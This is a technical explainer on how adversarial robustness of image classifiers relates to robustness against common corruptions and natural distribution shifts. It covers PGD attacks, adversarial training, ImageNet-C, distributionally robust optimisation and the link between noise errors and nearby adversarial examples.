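# How adversarial robustness relates to robustness against corruptions and distribution shift

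## What robustness tests measure: clean data, attacks, corruptions and shifted data

Robustness, in machine learning, is a trained model's ability to keep giving correct answers when its inputs change in ways that don't affect the correct answer. Researchers have studied it mostly on image classifiers, in two lines of work. One deals with adversarial robustness, which is robustness to tiny changes that an opponent makes to an image in order to cause an error. The other deals with changes that nobody designed to cause errors, such as noise, fog, a new camera or a different hospital. A wildlife camera or a hospital scanner will encounter the second kind of change far more often, but the first kind is easier to define exactly and to train against. Researchers therefore want to know whether progress against attacks is related to robustness against the second kind of change.

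### A classifier and its ordinary test

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x and returns a label y. If the input is a photograph of a panda, x is a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, and the correct y is "panda". The classifiers discussed here are mostly neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, the weights θ. The network outputs a probability for each possible class, and its answer is the class with the highest probability.

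The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly those probabilities fit the correct label. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class. A network that gives "panda" a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1 on this photograph, and one that gives it 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss over a set of labelled examples.

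Theorists treat those examples as random draws from a training distribution D, which fixes how often each combination of image and label occurs. Nobody can compute a model's error over all of D, so developers hold back some examples and measure the share that the model classifies correctly, called its clean accuracy. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) point out in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* that nearly all empirical evaluation in machine learning uses this share as a proxy for performance on D. The sampling error is small. With 10,000 test images, the 95% confidence interval is at most about one percentage point either way, and the standard test set of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, has 50,000 images. But clean accuracy doesn't measure how the model performs on inputs that D rarely or never produces.

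### Attacks inside a small ball

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, changed each value in an ImageNet photograph by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The two images look the same to a person, but GoogLeNet, a strong network of the time, changed its label from "panda" to "gibbon". The example is now the standard illustration of the subject, and a review, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), reprints it with both labels.

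The altered photograph is an adversarial example, an input that someone has changed, within limits, so that the model makes a mistake although the correct label stays the same. The allowed changes form the perturbation set S, which is usually an ℓp ball of radius ε, meaning all changes δ whose size is at most ε under a chosen norm. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the size of a change is the largest change to any single value, so every pixel may change slightly at once. Under ℓ2, it is the Euclidean length of the whole change, so an attacker can concentrate the change on a few pixels or spread it thinly over many. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021), a public leaderboard of defences, fixes the ℓ∞ radius at 4/255 for ImageNet and at 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The field settled on such values because no change inside the ball should alter the true label.

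Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every perturbation δ in the allowed set S. An input counts as an error if even one perturbation makes the model wrong. Since S includes making no change, robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy.

Computing robust accuracy exactly is intractable for networks of useful size, so evaluators attack the model and count the images it still classifies correctly. A successful attack proves the model wrong somewhere in the ball, but a better attack might succeed where another fails, so the measured figure is an upper bound that can be far above the true one. The standard attack suite, AutoAttack, runs four attacks in sequence and measured one defence's robust accuracy at 18.50%. When Croce and colleagues restarted one of the four from 30 random points instead of one, the figure fell to 7.40%. Certification methods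 give a lower bound, which is often far below the true value.

### How a projected-gradient attack works, and how training uses it

Ordinary training computes how the loss changes with each weight and adjusts the weights to reduce it. An attack keeps the weights fixed, computes how the loss changes with each pixel value, and adjusts the pixels to increase the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues did this in a single step, adding ε to every value whose increase raises the loss and subtracting ε from the others. Small changes are enough because their effects add up across many pixels. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, changing every input by ε in this way shifts the output by εmn, which grows with n even when ε stays fixed.

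Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats the step with corrections. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made it the reference attack. With an ℓ∞ ball, PGD runs on the panda photograph as follows.

1. Pick a random starting point inside the ball around the photograph.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value at the current point.
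3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project back into the ball: if a value now lies more than ε from the original, reset it to the nearest value allowed.
5. Repeat from the second step for a fixed number of rounds, and if the label is still "panda", perhaps start again elsewhere in the ball.

In symbols, where Π is the projection and xᵗ the image after t rounds:

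xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign ∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y) )

PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst point, because the loss has many local peaks. To investigate, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The peaks it found were far apart, but their loss values clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, though they acknowledged that isolated higher peaks might exist.

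Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. For each batch of images the procedure first runs PGD against the current network, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images in place of the originals. The network changes, so the next batch needs fresh attacks. Written as an objective, this is a min-max problem:

minimise over θ the average, over (x, y) from D, of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

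The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. A network with near-zero loss in this formula would have no adversarial examples inside S. Real networks fall well short of this. The 2017 CIFAR-10 model kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks its makers tried, although their network for handwritten digits kept 89%. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a review of the field by Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), reports that adversarial training can take up to fifty times as much computation as standard training. The review adds that training against one ball may not protect against another. For example, a model hardened against ℓ∞ changes may remain vulnerable to ℓ1 changes, which alter few pixels by a lot.

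### Common corruptions

Fog degrades a photograph in the same way whatever network will later classify it. For degradations of this kind the usual test is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made by running 15 algorithmic effects over the ImageNet validation images:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
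- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each effect comes at five levels of severity, which makes 75 corrupted versions of every image. Where possible, the effects vary at random, so no two images have the same fog. Hendrycks and Dietterich also provided one extra effect per group for further experiments, and some later work includes these. For instance, *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes ImageNet-C as having 19 corruption types. Two published ImageNet-C scores may therefore be based on different sets of corruptions.

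Corruption tests measure the average chance that a model is right on c(x), over images x and corruptions c. For each of 15 effects, Hendrycks and Dietterich sum a model's error rates over five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an early network. The mean of the 15 ratios is the mean corruption error. ResNet-50, a later and much better network, scores 76.7, or roughly three quarters of AlexNet's errors. But its error rate on clean images is 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%, so most of its advantage is already present without corruption. A second measure subtracts the clean error first, to compare only the deterioration. By that measure, robustness declined slightly from AlexNet to ResNet. Many later evaluations, including RobustBench, skip the division and report plain average accuracy.

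The protocol discourages training on the test corruptions, because a model trained on these 15 may do well on them and still fail on others.

### Natural distribution shifts

Corruptions and attacks both edit existing images. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) therefore call both synthetic, and reserve "natural" for test sets of unmodified images collected differently from the training data.

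The mildest such set, ImageNetV2, is a deliberate copy of the original ImageNet test set. Recht and colleagues went back to the photo site Flickr, took pictures from a similar period, and repeated the original labelling procedure until they had 10,000 new images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points across models, too much for sampling error to explain. Years of tuning on the old test set probably don't explain the drop either, because the ranking of models hardly changed and the newer models lost less. The remaining explanation is some difference between the two distributions that the builders had tried and failed to remove. How much of the drop reflects the models is open to dispute. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) cites a reanalysis that puts the drop at 3.6% after correcting for biases in how the new set was built. Researchers also disagree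 on how to classify the set. Taori and colleagues treat it as a distribution shift, whereas *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) lists it under in-distribution tests.

Hendrycks and colleagues went further with ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, embroideries, toys and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. The original ImageNet annotators had been told to accept only photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues also collected Google StreetView images of shopfronts. The training images are from North America in 2019, and each test set changes only one of the year, the camera or the country (to France). *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) gathers ten datasets from real applications, including tumour detection tested on a hospital absent from training and animal recognition tested on new camera traps. More recently, *CNS-Bench* (2025) uses image generators to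 make shifts that grow gradually, as many real ones do.

Statisticians sort shifts by which part of the joint distribution of inputs and labels moves.

- Covariate shift: the inputs change but the right label for a given input does not, as when a vision model trained on daytime images goes to work at night, an example from *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025).
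- Label shift: the classes change in frequency but each class looks the same as before, as when prevention makes an infection rarer without altering its symptoms, the case that *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025) describes.
- Subpopulation shift: the test data come from groups already present in training, but in different proportions, so that a model with a good average may fail on a group that was rare.

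Raw accuracy on shifted data mixes up two things. Suppose one model goes from 80% on the standard test to 75% on the shifted one, and another from 90% to 76%. The second is ahead on the shifted data but has lost far more on the way. Taori and colleagues separate the two with effective robustness. They fit a curve β through the results of standard models, which gives the shifted accuracy to expect at each level of clean accuracy, and credit a model only with the excess:

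effective robustness = accuracy on shifted data − β(clean accuracy)

A model on the curve scores zero, however accurate it is.

### Who chooses the change, and how far it may go

Two questions put these tests in order: who picks the change, and how far from the training data it can take the input.

| Test | Who chooses | How far from the training data | What the score reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean test set | Chance, in drawing the sample | No distance | Average accuracy |
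| ImageNet-C | Chance, within a fixed list of effects | Slight to severe degradation | Average over effects and severities |
| Natural shifts | The world, through how data arise | From a close copy to paintings or a new hospital | Average accuracy, or accuracy on the worst group |
| ℓp attack | An opponent who knows the model | At most ε from an ordinary test image | Accuracy under the worst allowed change |

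An attack searches for the worst input but stays very close to the clean data, while natural shifts often move far from it with no opponent choosing the inputs. A score on one therefore cannot simply replace a score on the other. Cases in between show that how inputs are chosen and how far they are from clean data are separate questions. ImageNet-A consists of unedited web photographs, but its collectors kept only those that a ResNet-50 got wrong, so the selection was partly adversarial. Taori and colleagues also use a test that scores a model on its worst frame among neighbouring video frames. *OODRobustBench* (2023) measures adversarial robustness under distribution shift, so its inputs are both attacked and far from the clean data.

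Papers differ on whether an adversarial attack counts as a distribution shift. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (2026), which tests models on clean, corrupted and adversarial inputs, describes attacks as "malicious distribution shifts", while OODRobustBench treats an attack on ordinary test images as in-distribution. Which description is right depends on how one defines the distribution.

### Three claims about the relation

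People who say that adversarial robustness matters for robustness in general may mean any of three things.

Adversarial robustness can be seen as a special case of general robustness. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues describe general robustness as covering any change that keeps the meaning of the input, "imperceptible or not, random or adversarial". Small attacks are therefore included almost by definition, but they may or may not resemble the other changes it covers.

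A stronger claim is that a good score against attacks is evidence of a good score elsewhere. According to the same review, adversarial robustness can act as a proxy for other kinds of robustness and supply lower bounds on them, provided the attacker's perturbation set covers the changes one cares about. For most common corruptions, however, nobody has a mathematical description of the set of changes to cover. A bad score against attacks is no safer as evidence of bad scores elsewhere, because features that are fragile under attack need not be brittle under other shifts. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) tests medical classifiers on corruptions as well as attacks for this reason.

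The most practical claim is that adversarial robustness is a first step, and that work on attacks will bring wider robustness or at least bring it closer. Mądry and colleagues called robustness to well-defined attackers an "important stepping stone", though their goal was full resistance to attacks. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, extended the idea to corruptions, arguing that improvement on the two "should go hand in hand". Croce and colleagues call robustness to small ℓp changes necessary but not sufficient. Even if it is necessary, whether it should come first depends on how training against attacks affects performance on everything else.

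## In what sense adversarial robustness is a worst case within the distribution

A model's robust error rate equals its worst error rate over a particular family of small distribution shifts, so what we can infer from it about a real shift depends on whether that shift belongs to the family. Researchers often describe adversarial robustness as worst-case performance in-distribution, in contrast to average performance out-of-distribution. This is only partly right, because an attack starts from an ordinary test image but usually ends with one that the training distribution would almost never produce.

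### Three averages over the same inputs

Let ℓ(x, y) be the loss of a fixed model on an input x with correct label y. The average loss is called the risk. If ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is simply an error rate. The tests compared so far correspond to three risks:

- clean risk: the average, over (x, y) from D, of ℓ(x, y)
- corruption risk: the average, over (x, y) from D and over corruptions c, of ℓ(c(x), y)
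- robust risk: the average, over (x, y) from D, of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(x + δ, y) ]

All three risks average over the same inputs and differ only in what happens to each input before the model classifies it. Corruptions don't depend on the model, so the corruption risk is the average loss on one other distribution, the distribution of corrupted images. The robust risk doesn't look like an average loss on any single distribution, because the worst perturbation δ changes from model to model.

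If a corruption never moves an image by more than ε, the risk under that corruption cannot exceed the robust risk, because an average is never larger than a maximum. Many corruptions move images much further than ε. For example, brightening a photograph by a tenth of the full range changes every pixel by 0.1, more than six times the standard ImageNet radius of 4/255.

The panda photograph is a normal draw from D, but a camera is extremely unlikely to add the pattern that gets it classified as a "gibbon". In *Improving Robustness against Real-World and Worst-Case Distribution Shifts through Decision Region Quantification*, Schwinn, Bungert and colleagues (2022) accordingly class optimised adversarial examples as "worst-case distribution shifts", and corruptions, rotations and artistic renditions as real-world ones.

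### Three readings of "worst case in-distribution"

The phrase can refer to nearby changes, to reweighting, or to rare but genuine inputs. A general framework called distributionally robust optimisation helps to keep them apart. It trains a model for the worst distribution in a chosen set 𝒬:

minimise over θ [ max over Q in 𝒬 of the average loss on Q ]

Under the nearby-changes reading, the adversary takes typical inputs and alters each one slightly. Robust accuracy measures accuracy on these altered inputs, which D may never produce.

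Under the reweighting reading, the adversary cannot create or alter any input and can only change how often each one occurs. The set 𝒬 is then usually a ball in one of two divergences, where q(x) and d(x) are the densities of Q and D:

KL(Q‖D) = average, over x from Q, of log( q(x) / d(x) )

χ²(Q‖D) = average, over x from D, of ( q(x) / d(x) − 1 )²

Both are infinite if Q produces inputs that D never does, so a ball of any finite radius contains only reweighted versions of D. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, write that divergences of this kind suit a fixed set of possible inputs, while the transport distances discussed next also allow unseen ones. If a model's clean error is e, its worst error in a χ² ball of radius r is e + √( r·e(1 − e) ), as long as that is at most 1. With e = 5% and r = 0.5, the worst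 error is about 20%, reached when the inputs the model already gets wrong become about four times as common.

Subgroup-robust training is a coarser form of reweighting. It divides the data into known groups, such as hospitals or demographic groups, and minimises the highest average loss among them. This protects against any change in the groups' proportions, but not against changes in how common different inputs are within a group.

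Under the remaining reading, the adversary must present an input that D could have produced, however rarely. The model also makes such errors under ordinary conditions, so a large enough clean test would eventually find them if they have any probability. Researchers look for these errors in experiments on the data manifold, the set of realistic images. The errors also matter to theory because, as Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues note, a standard way of bounding the gap between training and test error can become useless for classifiers that have in-distribution adversarial examples.

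A model can do well under one reading of "worst case" and badly under another. Suppose all inputs of one class lie at −5 on a line, all inputs of the other lie at +5, and a model puts its boundary at 4.5. It makes no errors on D, so it makes none under any reweighting of D and none on any genuine input. But an attacker who can move points by 1 can make it misclassify every input at +5. Suppose another model misclassifies every member of a group that makes up 1% of the data, and all inputs lie far from its boundary. Small attacks leave its error at 1%, but reweighting the data to include only that group raises its error to 100%. High robust accuracy therefore does not guarantee high accuracy on rare subgroups.

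### Robust risk as the worst small distribution shift

The nearby-changes reading also fits the framework of distributionally robust optimisation, provided one measures the distance between distributions in the right way. Wasserstein distances measure how far one has to move probability to turn one distribution into another. The ∞ version, W∞, records only the longest move. In the informal definition of *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024), Q is within ε of D if one can produce Q by moving each point by at most ε. Here the points must also keep their labels. The equivalence is then:

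max over Q with W∞(D, Q) ≤ ε of [ average loss on Q ] = average, over (x, y) from D, of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(x + δ, y) ]

The right-hand side is the robust risk. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) gives a short proof that the two sides are equal, by showing that each is at least as large as the other.

1. For every (x, y), choose the point x* in the ball around x where the loss is highest, and let Q* be the distribution of the pairs (x*, y). No point has moved by more than ε, so Q* is one of the distributions allowed on the left. Its average loss is exactly the robust risk, so the left side is at least as large as the right.
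2. Take any allowed Q. By the definition of W∞, one can pair each input x′ from Q with an input x from D that has the same label and lies at most ε away. The loss at x′ cannot exceed the worst loss in the ball around x. Averaging over all the pairs shows that the loss on Q is at most the robust risk.

This proof assumes a loss that is continuous or takes finitely many values. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, extend the result to a much wider class of losses. The main difficulty is that the worst loss in a ball can be such an irregular function of x that its average is undefined, and they establish conditions that rule this out. They also show that, under a mild continuity condition, an adversary who randomises gains nothing over one who follows a fixed rule for moving each point.

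The equivalence largely settles the dispute over whether an attack counts as a distribution shift. Robust accuracy can be described either as worst-case accuracy around in-distribution inputs or as average accuracy on the worst shifted distribution within ε. But that worst distribution depends on the model, so each model's robust accuracy is measured on the shift that lowers its own accuracy most, whereas ImageNet-C scores all models on the same images.

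Pydi and Jog point out that if a point keeps its original label after being perturbed, even the best possible classifier for D can have a positive robust risk. Robust risk can be zero only if the classes lie at least 2ε apart. Otherwise the adversary can move a point to where the other class is more common, and predicting that class there counts as an error. Some researchers avoid this by comparing the model's prediction with the true label at the perturbed point. Benchmarks keep the original label and limit the problem by using a small ε.

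### A worked example in one dimension

Suppose two equally common classes have normal distributions with standard deviation 1, the negative class centred at −2 and the positive class at +2, and the model's decision boundary is at 0. The model misclassifies positive examples that fall more than two standard deviations below their class mean. The clean error for this class is Φ(−2) = 2.3%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution function, and by symmetry the negative class has the same error.

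Now an adversary can move every point by up to ε = 1. The best move is always straight toward the boundary, and the model then misclassifies every point that started within 1 of the boundary. The robust error is Φ(−1) = 15.9%. The adversary has in effect shifted the two class means to −1 and +1, which gives the worst distribution Q* from the proof.

A random change of the same size causes fewer errors. If a coin toss decides whether each point moves by 1 toward the boundary or away from it, the error is the average of Φ(−1) and Φ(−3), or 8.0%.

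Now suppose the data actually shift, for example because new equipment makes the classes look more alike. If both means move 0.5 toward the boundary, every point moves by 0.5, so the shift lies inside the ball. The error is Φ(−1.5) = 6.7%, which is below the robust error of 15.9%, as the equivalence requires. If both means move by 1.5, the shift lies outside the ball, so the robust error no longer bounds the error, which rises to Φ(−0.5) = 30.9%.

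No other boundary would do better against this adversary. Pydi and Jog treat the problem as a game between the adversary and the classifier, and show that the lowest achievable robust risk equals the lowest error a classifier can reach after the adversary has picked the two class distributions. With means at −1 and +1, the best classifier has an error of 15.9%. At ε = 2 the adversary can place both classes on top of each other, and every classifier has an error of at least 50%. So part of a model's robust error may come from the overlap of the classes at that radius rather than from a defect in the model.

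### Replacing the limit on each point with an average budget

The W∞ ball limits how far each point can move, so it admits a shift that moves every point by 0.9 but excludes one that moves a single rare point by 5. Sinha and colleagues relax this by limiting only the average size of the moves. They usually measure a move by its squared distance ‖x′ − x‖² and count a change of label as infinite. An adversary with budget B may then leave most points alone and move a few a long way.

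In the Gaussian example with B = 1, the mean squared move can be at most 1. Points near the boundary need the smallest moves to become errors, so the adversary moves every correctly classified point within about 2.06 of the boundary onto it, where a tie counts as an error, and leaves the rest in place. This brings the mean squared move to 1 and raises the error to 52.5%, compared with 15.9% when each point can move by at most 1.

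| Change to the two classes | Error | Every move at most 1 | Mean squared move at most 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | Yes | Yes |
| Means 0.5 closer to the boundary | 6.7% | Yes | Yes |
| Random-sign moves of size 1 | 8.0% | Yes | Yes |
| Standard deviation raised from 1 to 1.5 | 9.1% | No | Yes |
| Worst change with a limit of 1 per point | 15.9% | Yes | Yes |
| Means 1.5 closer to the boundary | 30.9% | No | No |
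| Worst change with an average budget of 1 | 52.5% | No | Yes |

A budget on the average move allows some shifts that a budget on each point's move excludes, and the wider spread is an example. Points in the tails have to move arbitrarily far, so the shift lies outside every W∞ ball, yet the mean squared move is only 0.25. The error under this shift is 9.1%, below the robust error of 15.9%. The robust error is guaranteed to be an upper bound only for shifts inside the ball, but a shift outside it can still have a low error.

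Any set of moves that respects a limit of ε per point also has a mean squared move of at most ε². The average-budget worst case is therefore always at least as bad, and robustness against it is the stricter demand. Computing it directly is intractable for deep networks, but a duality result turns the budget into a price γ per unit of cost:

worst average loss with budget B = min over γ ≥ 0 of { γB + average, over (x, y) from D, of φγ(x, y) }

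φγ(x, y) = max over x′ of { ℓ(x′, y) − γ‖x′ − x‖² }

Sinha and colleagues fix γ and train on φγ. For each training example, they use gradient ascent to maximize the loss minus the penalty for moving the example, then update the weights at the point they reach. If the loss is smooth in x and γ is large enough, this objective has a single peak, so gradient ascent finds the true worst point, which PGD does not guarantee. The condition holds only for small perturbations, and it requires smooth activation functions rather than ReLU, whose sharp corner makes the problem NP-hard.

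For any value of γ, the same formula gives a certificate, which is an upper bound on the worst loss. Sinha and colleagues prove that a bound computed on n training examples also holds for D after adding an error term that shrinks like 1/√n. They concede that this term may be too large for security-critical use. In their test on handwritten digits, every training method kept at least 99% clean accuracy. Their method matched or beat PGD training against imperceptible attacks but did worse against large ones. It took five to ten times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other forms of adversarial training.

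### What the theory of 2025 and 2026 adds

Training and attack algorithms rarely use error rates directly, relying instead on surrogate losses such as cross-entropy, which have useful gradients. The equivalence holds for each loss separately, but it doesn't guarantee that two losses rank models in the same order. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, prove that ranking by worst-case loss always agrees with ranking by robust accuracy only if the loss is essentially the error rate, up to a positive factor and a constant for each label. Cross-entropy doesn't meet this condition, and the two rankings can disagree to an extreme degree.

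A model can have better worst-case cross-entropy than another and still have a higher robust error. Suppose that, in a two-class problem, one model gives the correct class a probability just above one half on every input. Its error is zero and its cross-entropy is about 0.693 per input. A second model gives the correct class a probability just below one half on 99% of inputs and close to one on the other 1%, for an average cross-entropy of about 0.686. If neither model's outputs change within the ball, the second has the better worst-case cross-entropy but a robust error of 99%. Le and colleagues also found pairs of trained CIFAR-10 classifiers whose ranking reversed between the two measures.

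They also build attacks for average budgets. Their method first searches for misclassified inputs near each test image, then uses the budget on the errors that need the smallest perturbations, as the adversary did in the Gaussian example. Existing attacks move each image's whole weight to a single point. Across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the new method produced the lowest accuracy in most of the settings they tested, which suggests that earlier attacks had overstated robustness to this kind of shift.

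*Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) studies when low surrogate loss under attack leads to low robust error, using minimax theorems in which the adversary chooses distributions from W∞ balls. The best robust classifier is essentially unique exactly when, under some optimal attack, the region where both classes are equally likely has probability zero. In the Gaussian example, this condition holds at ε = 1, where the classes are equally likely only at 0, but fails at ε = 2, where the attack makes the classes identical.

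For wider robustness the most relevant result concerns performance on the shift that actually occurs. A worst-case guarantee can only get weaker as the ball grows, so by itself it offers no reason to choose a larger radius. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, instead bound the excess loss on a specific target distribution T. Ordinary training has a bound of the form L·W₁(D, T) plus a constant, where W₁ is the average distance moved and L limits how fast the loss can change with the input. Robust training over a ball of radius r has this one:

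excess loss on T ≤ L · ( distance from T to the nearest distribution in the ball ) + penalty(r) + constant

A larger r brings the ball closer to T and lowers the first term, but it also raises the penalty for guarding against shifts that never happen. Li and colleagues find that this approach is preferable when one knows the size of the shift but not its direction. Robust satisficing, a rival method that limits how quickly the loss may grow with distance from D, can do better when the direction is known and the size is badly underestimated. They tested the idea on inventory problems, not images, but the analysis fits adversarial training, in which ε encodes a guess about the shift's size but not its direction. Engineers who know that fog is coming cannot specify that with a norm ball.

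### Measures between the average and the worst case

A model that fails for one perturbation direction in a million has the same robust error as one that fails on most of the ball. The average error over random perturbations, by contrast, is barely affected by rare failures. Training to minimize that average is an old form of data augmentation, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) finds that such methods don't make classifiers robust enough to challenging perturbations.

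Several measures interpolate between the two. Each draws δ at random from the perturbation set, summarises the losses ℓ(x + δ, y) in one number per input, and averages that number over D. Rice and colleagues, in *Robustness Between the Worst and Average Case* (2021), use a power mean:

( average, over δ, of ℓ(x + δ, y)^q )^(1/q)

With q = 1 this is the plain average. As q grows, large losses dominate, and in the limit only the worst one counts, apart from failures that have zero probability. A related proposal uses a soft maximum with a parameter t, which behaves in the same way as t goes from 0 to infinity:

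(1/t) · log( average, over δ, of exp( t · ℓ(x + δ, y) ) )

Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, object that the power mean is hard to compute during training and that the gradients of the soft maximum become unstable at large t. They add that neither q nor t has a clear relation to the robustness of the resulting model, so users have little basis for choosing a value. Their own measure ignores a fixed share ρ of the perturbations:

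the smallest u such that ℓ(x + δ, y) ≤ u with probability at least 1 − ρ over δ

For error rates, this means an input counts as an error only if the model misclassifies more than a fraction ρ of its perturbed versions. At ρ = 0, the measure is again the worst case, except that it ignores failures with zero probability.

In the Gaussian example, let δ be uniform between −1 and 1. A positive example at position x, with x between −1 and 1, is misclassified by a fraction (1 − x)/2 of the moves. The power mean gives an error of 4.1% at q = 1, 7.4% at q = 2 and 13.3% at q = 10, and it approaches 15.9% as q grows. The measure of Robey and colleagues gives Φ(−1 − 2ρ), which is 15.9% at ρ = 0, 11.5% at ρ = 0.1, 6.7% at ρ = 0.25 and 2.3%, the clean error, at ρ = 0.5. Tolerating failure on a tenth of the moves removes about a third of the gap between worst-case and clean error without shrinking the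 ball.

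## How errors under random noise imply nearby adversarial examples

If a network misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies of a photograph, and its decision boundary is roughly flat around that photograph, then an adversarial example must lie very close to the photograph. Ford and colleagues used this fact to argue that attacks and corruptions should be treated as one problem. The geometry connects average and worst-case error, and under the right conditions one can calculate either from the other. The power mean and similar measures instead blend the two through a parameter that someone has to choose.

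### The size of the error set and the distance to it

A model's error set E contains every input on which the model is wrong. Take a clean image x₀ and let q be the distribution of its noisy copies, all of which keep the correct label of x₀. Ford and colleagues define both kinds of robustness through E:

- corruption robustness: the probability that a random draw from q lies outside E
- adversarial robustness: the probability that a random draw from D lies more than ε from the nearest point of E

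Corruption robustness depends on how much of the noise distribution lies in the error set E, while adversarial robustness depends on the distance from the photograph to the nearest error. In principle, neither quantity determines the other. An attacker could easily find a thin sliver of errors right next to the photograph, but random noise would almost never hit it. A large region of errors far away could contain much of the noise distribution and still leave the photograph's surroundings free of errors. Any link between the two must come from the shape of E.

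### The half-space formula

For a linear model the shape is simple. The decision boundary is a flat plane, and E is the half-space on its far side. Let d be the distance from x₀ to the plane and u the direction of length 1 that points straight at it. Gaussian noise z adds an independent normal value with standard deviation σ to each of the n pixel values. The noisy image is an error when z carries it at least d in the direction u. Gaussian noise of this kind has the same spread in every direction, so its component along u is also normal with standard deviation σ, whatever n is. The error rate μ is therefore

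μ = Φ(−d/σ)

and solving for d gives

d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

Ford and colleagues work through the case of a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, the nearest error is at distance 0.23, regardless of the number of dimensions n. The typical length of the noise is σ√n, because its squared length is a sum of n terms that average σ² each. In three dimensions that is 0.17, less than the distance to the nearest error. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so typical noise has length 5.54, about 24 times the distance to the nearest error. For an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 values, the noise would have length 39, and the nearest error would still be at distance 0.23.

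The gap arises because nearly all of the noise runs parallel to the boundary, whereas an attacker uses the whole perturbation to move the image straight toward it. The noisy images also lie near the surface of a sphere of radius σ√n around x₀. Most of the surface of a high-dimensional sphere is close to its equator, so a plane that cuts off even 1% of the surface must pass very near the centre.

The formula also shows how much a model's error rate in noise must fall to move the nearest error a little farther away. To double the distance from 0.23 to 0.47 at σ = 0.1, the error rate must fall from one in 100 to about one in 600,000. Ford and colleagues calculate that even in very heavy noise, at σ = 0.6, the error rate would have to be below 10⁻¹⁵ before the nearest error could be more than 5 away. On ImageNet, a change of length 5 is almost imperceptible.

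### How well real networks fit the formula

Neural networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues measured how far the networks depart from the formula. For each test image, they found the σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to search for the nearest error within an ℓ2 distance of 1. They tested CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks trained normally or with Gaussian noise, and the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues. Most images fell close to the line for a linear model. The adversarially trained network departed from that line most, with errors farther away than its performance in noise would predict. But PGD can miss closer errors, so the true distances may be shorter than the measured ones.

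The formula's prediction can be close, as it was for one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network misclassified about 1.7% of the image's noisy copies at σ = 0.05, which by the formula puts an error at distance 0.11. PGD found one at 0.12, whereas typical noise at that σ has length 2.8. Ford and colleagues then averaged many of the errors that random noise had produced. The average was also an error, and it lay only 0.33 from the clean image. This is expected if the errors fill a half-space, because averaging cancels the parts of the noise parallel to the boundary and leaves the part that crosses it.

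The formula is less accurate for a photograph of a panda. At σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies "miniature poodle". From that rate, the formula predicts that the nearest image with that label is at distance 0.246, and an attack targeting the label found one at 0.189. But an attack that could target any label found an image labelled "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024. An estimate based on the rate of one kind of error in noise can therefore be much larger than the distance to the nearest error of any kind.

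### What the isoperimetric inequality proves

For images that already carry noise, there is a result that needs no assumption about the model. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality is a relative of the fact that a circle encloses a given area with the shortest possible fence. Among all sets that catch the same share μ of Gaussian noise, a half-space grows the least in probability when one extends it by ε in every direction. For any error set E that noisy copies of x₀ hit with probability μ, this means

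probability, over x from q, that E is within ε of x ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ )

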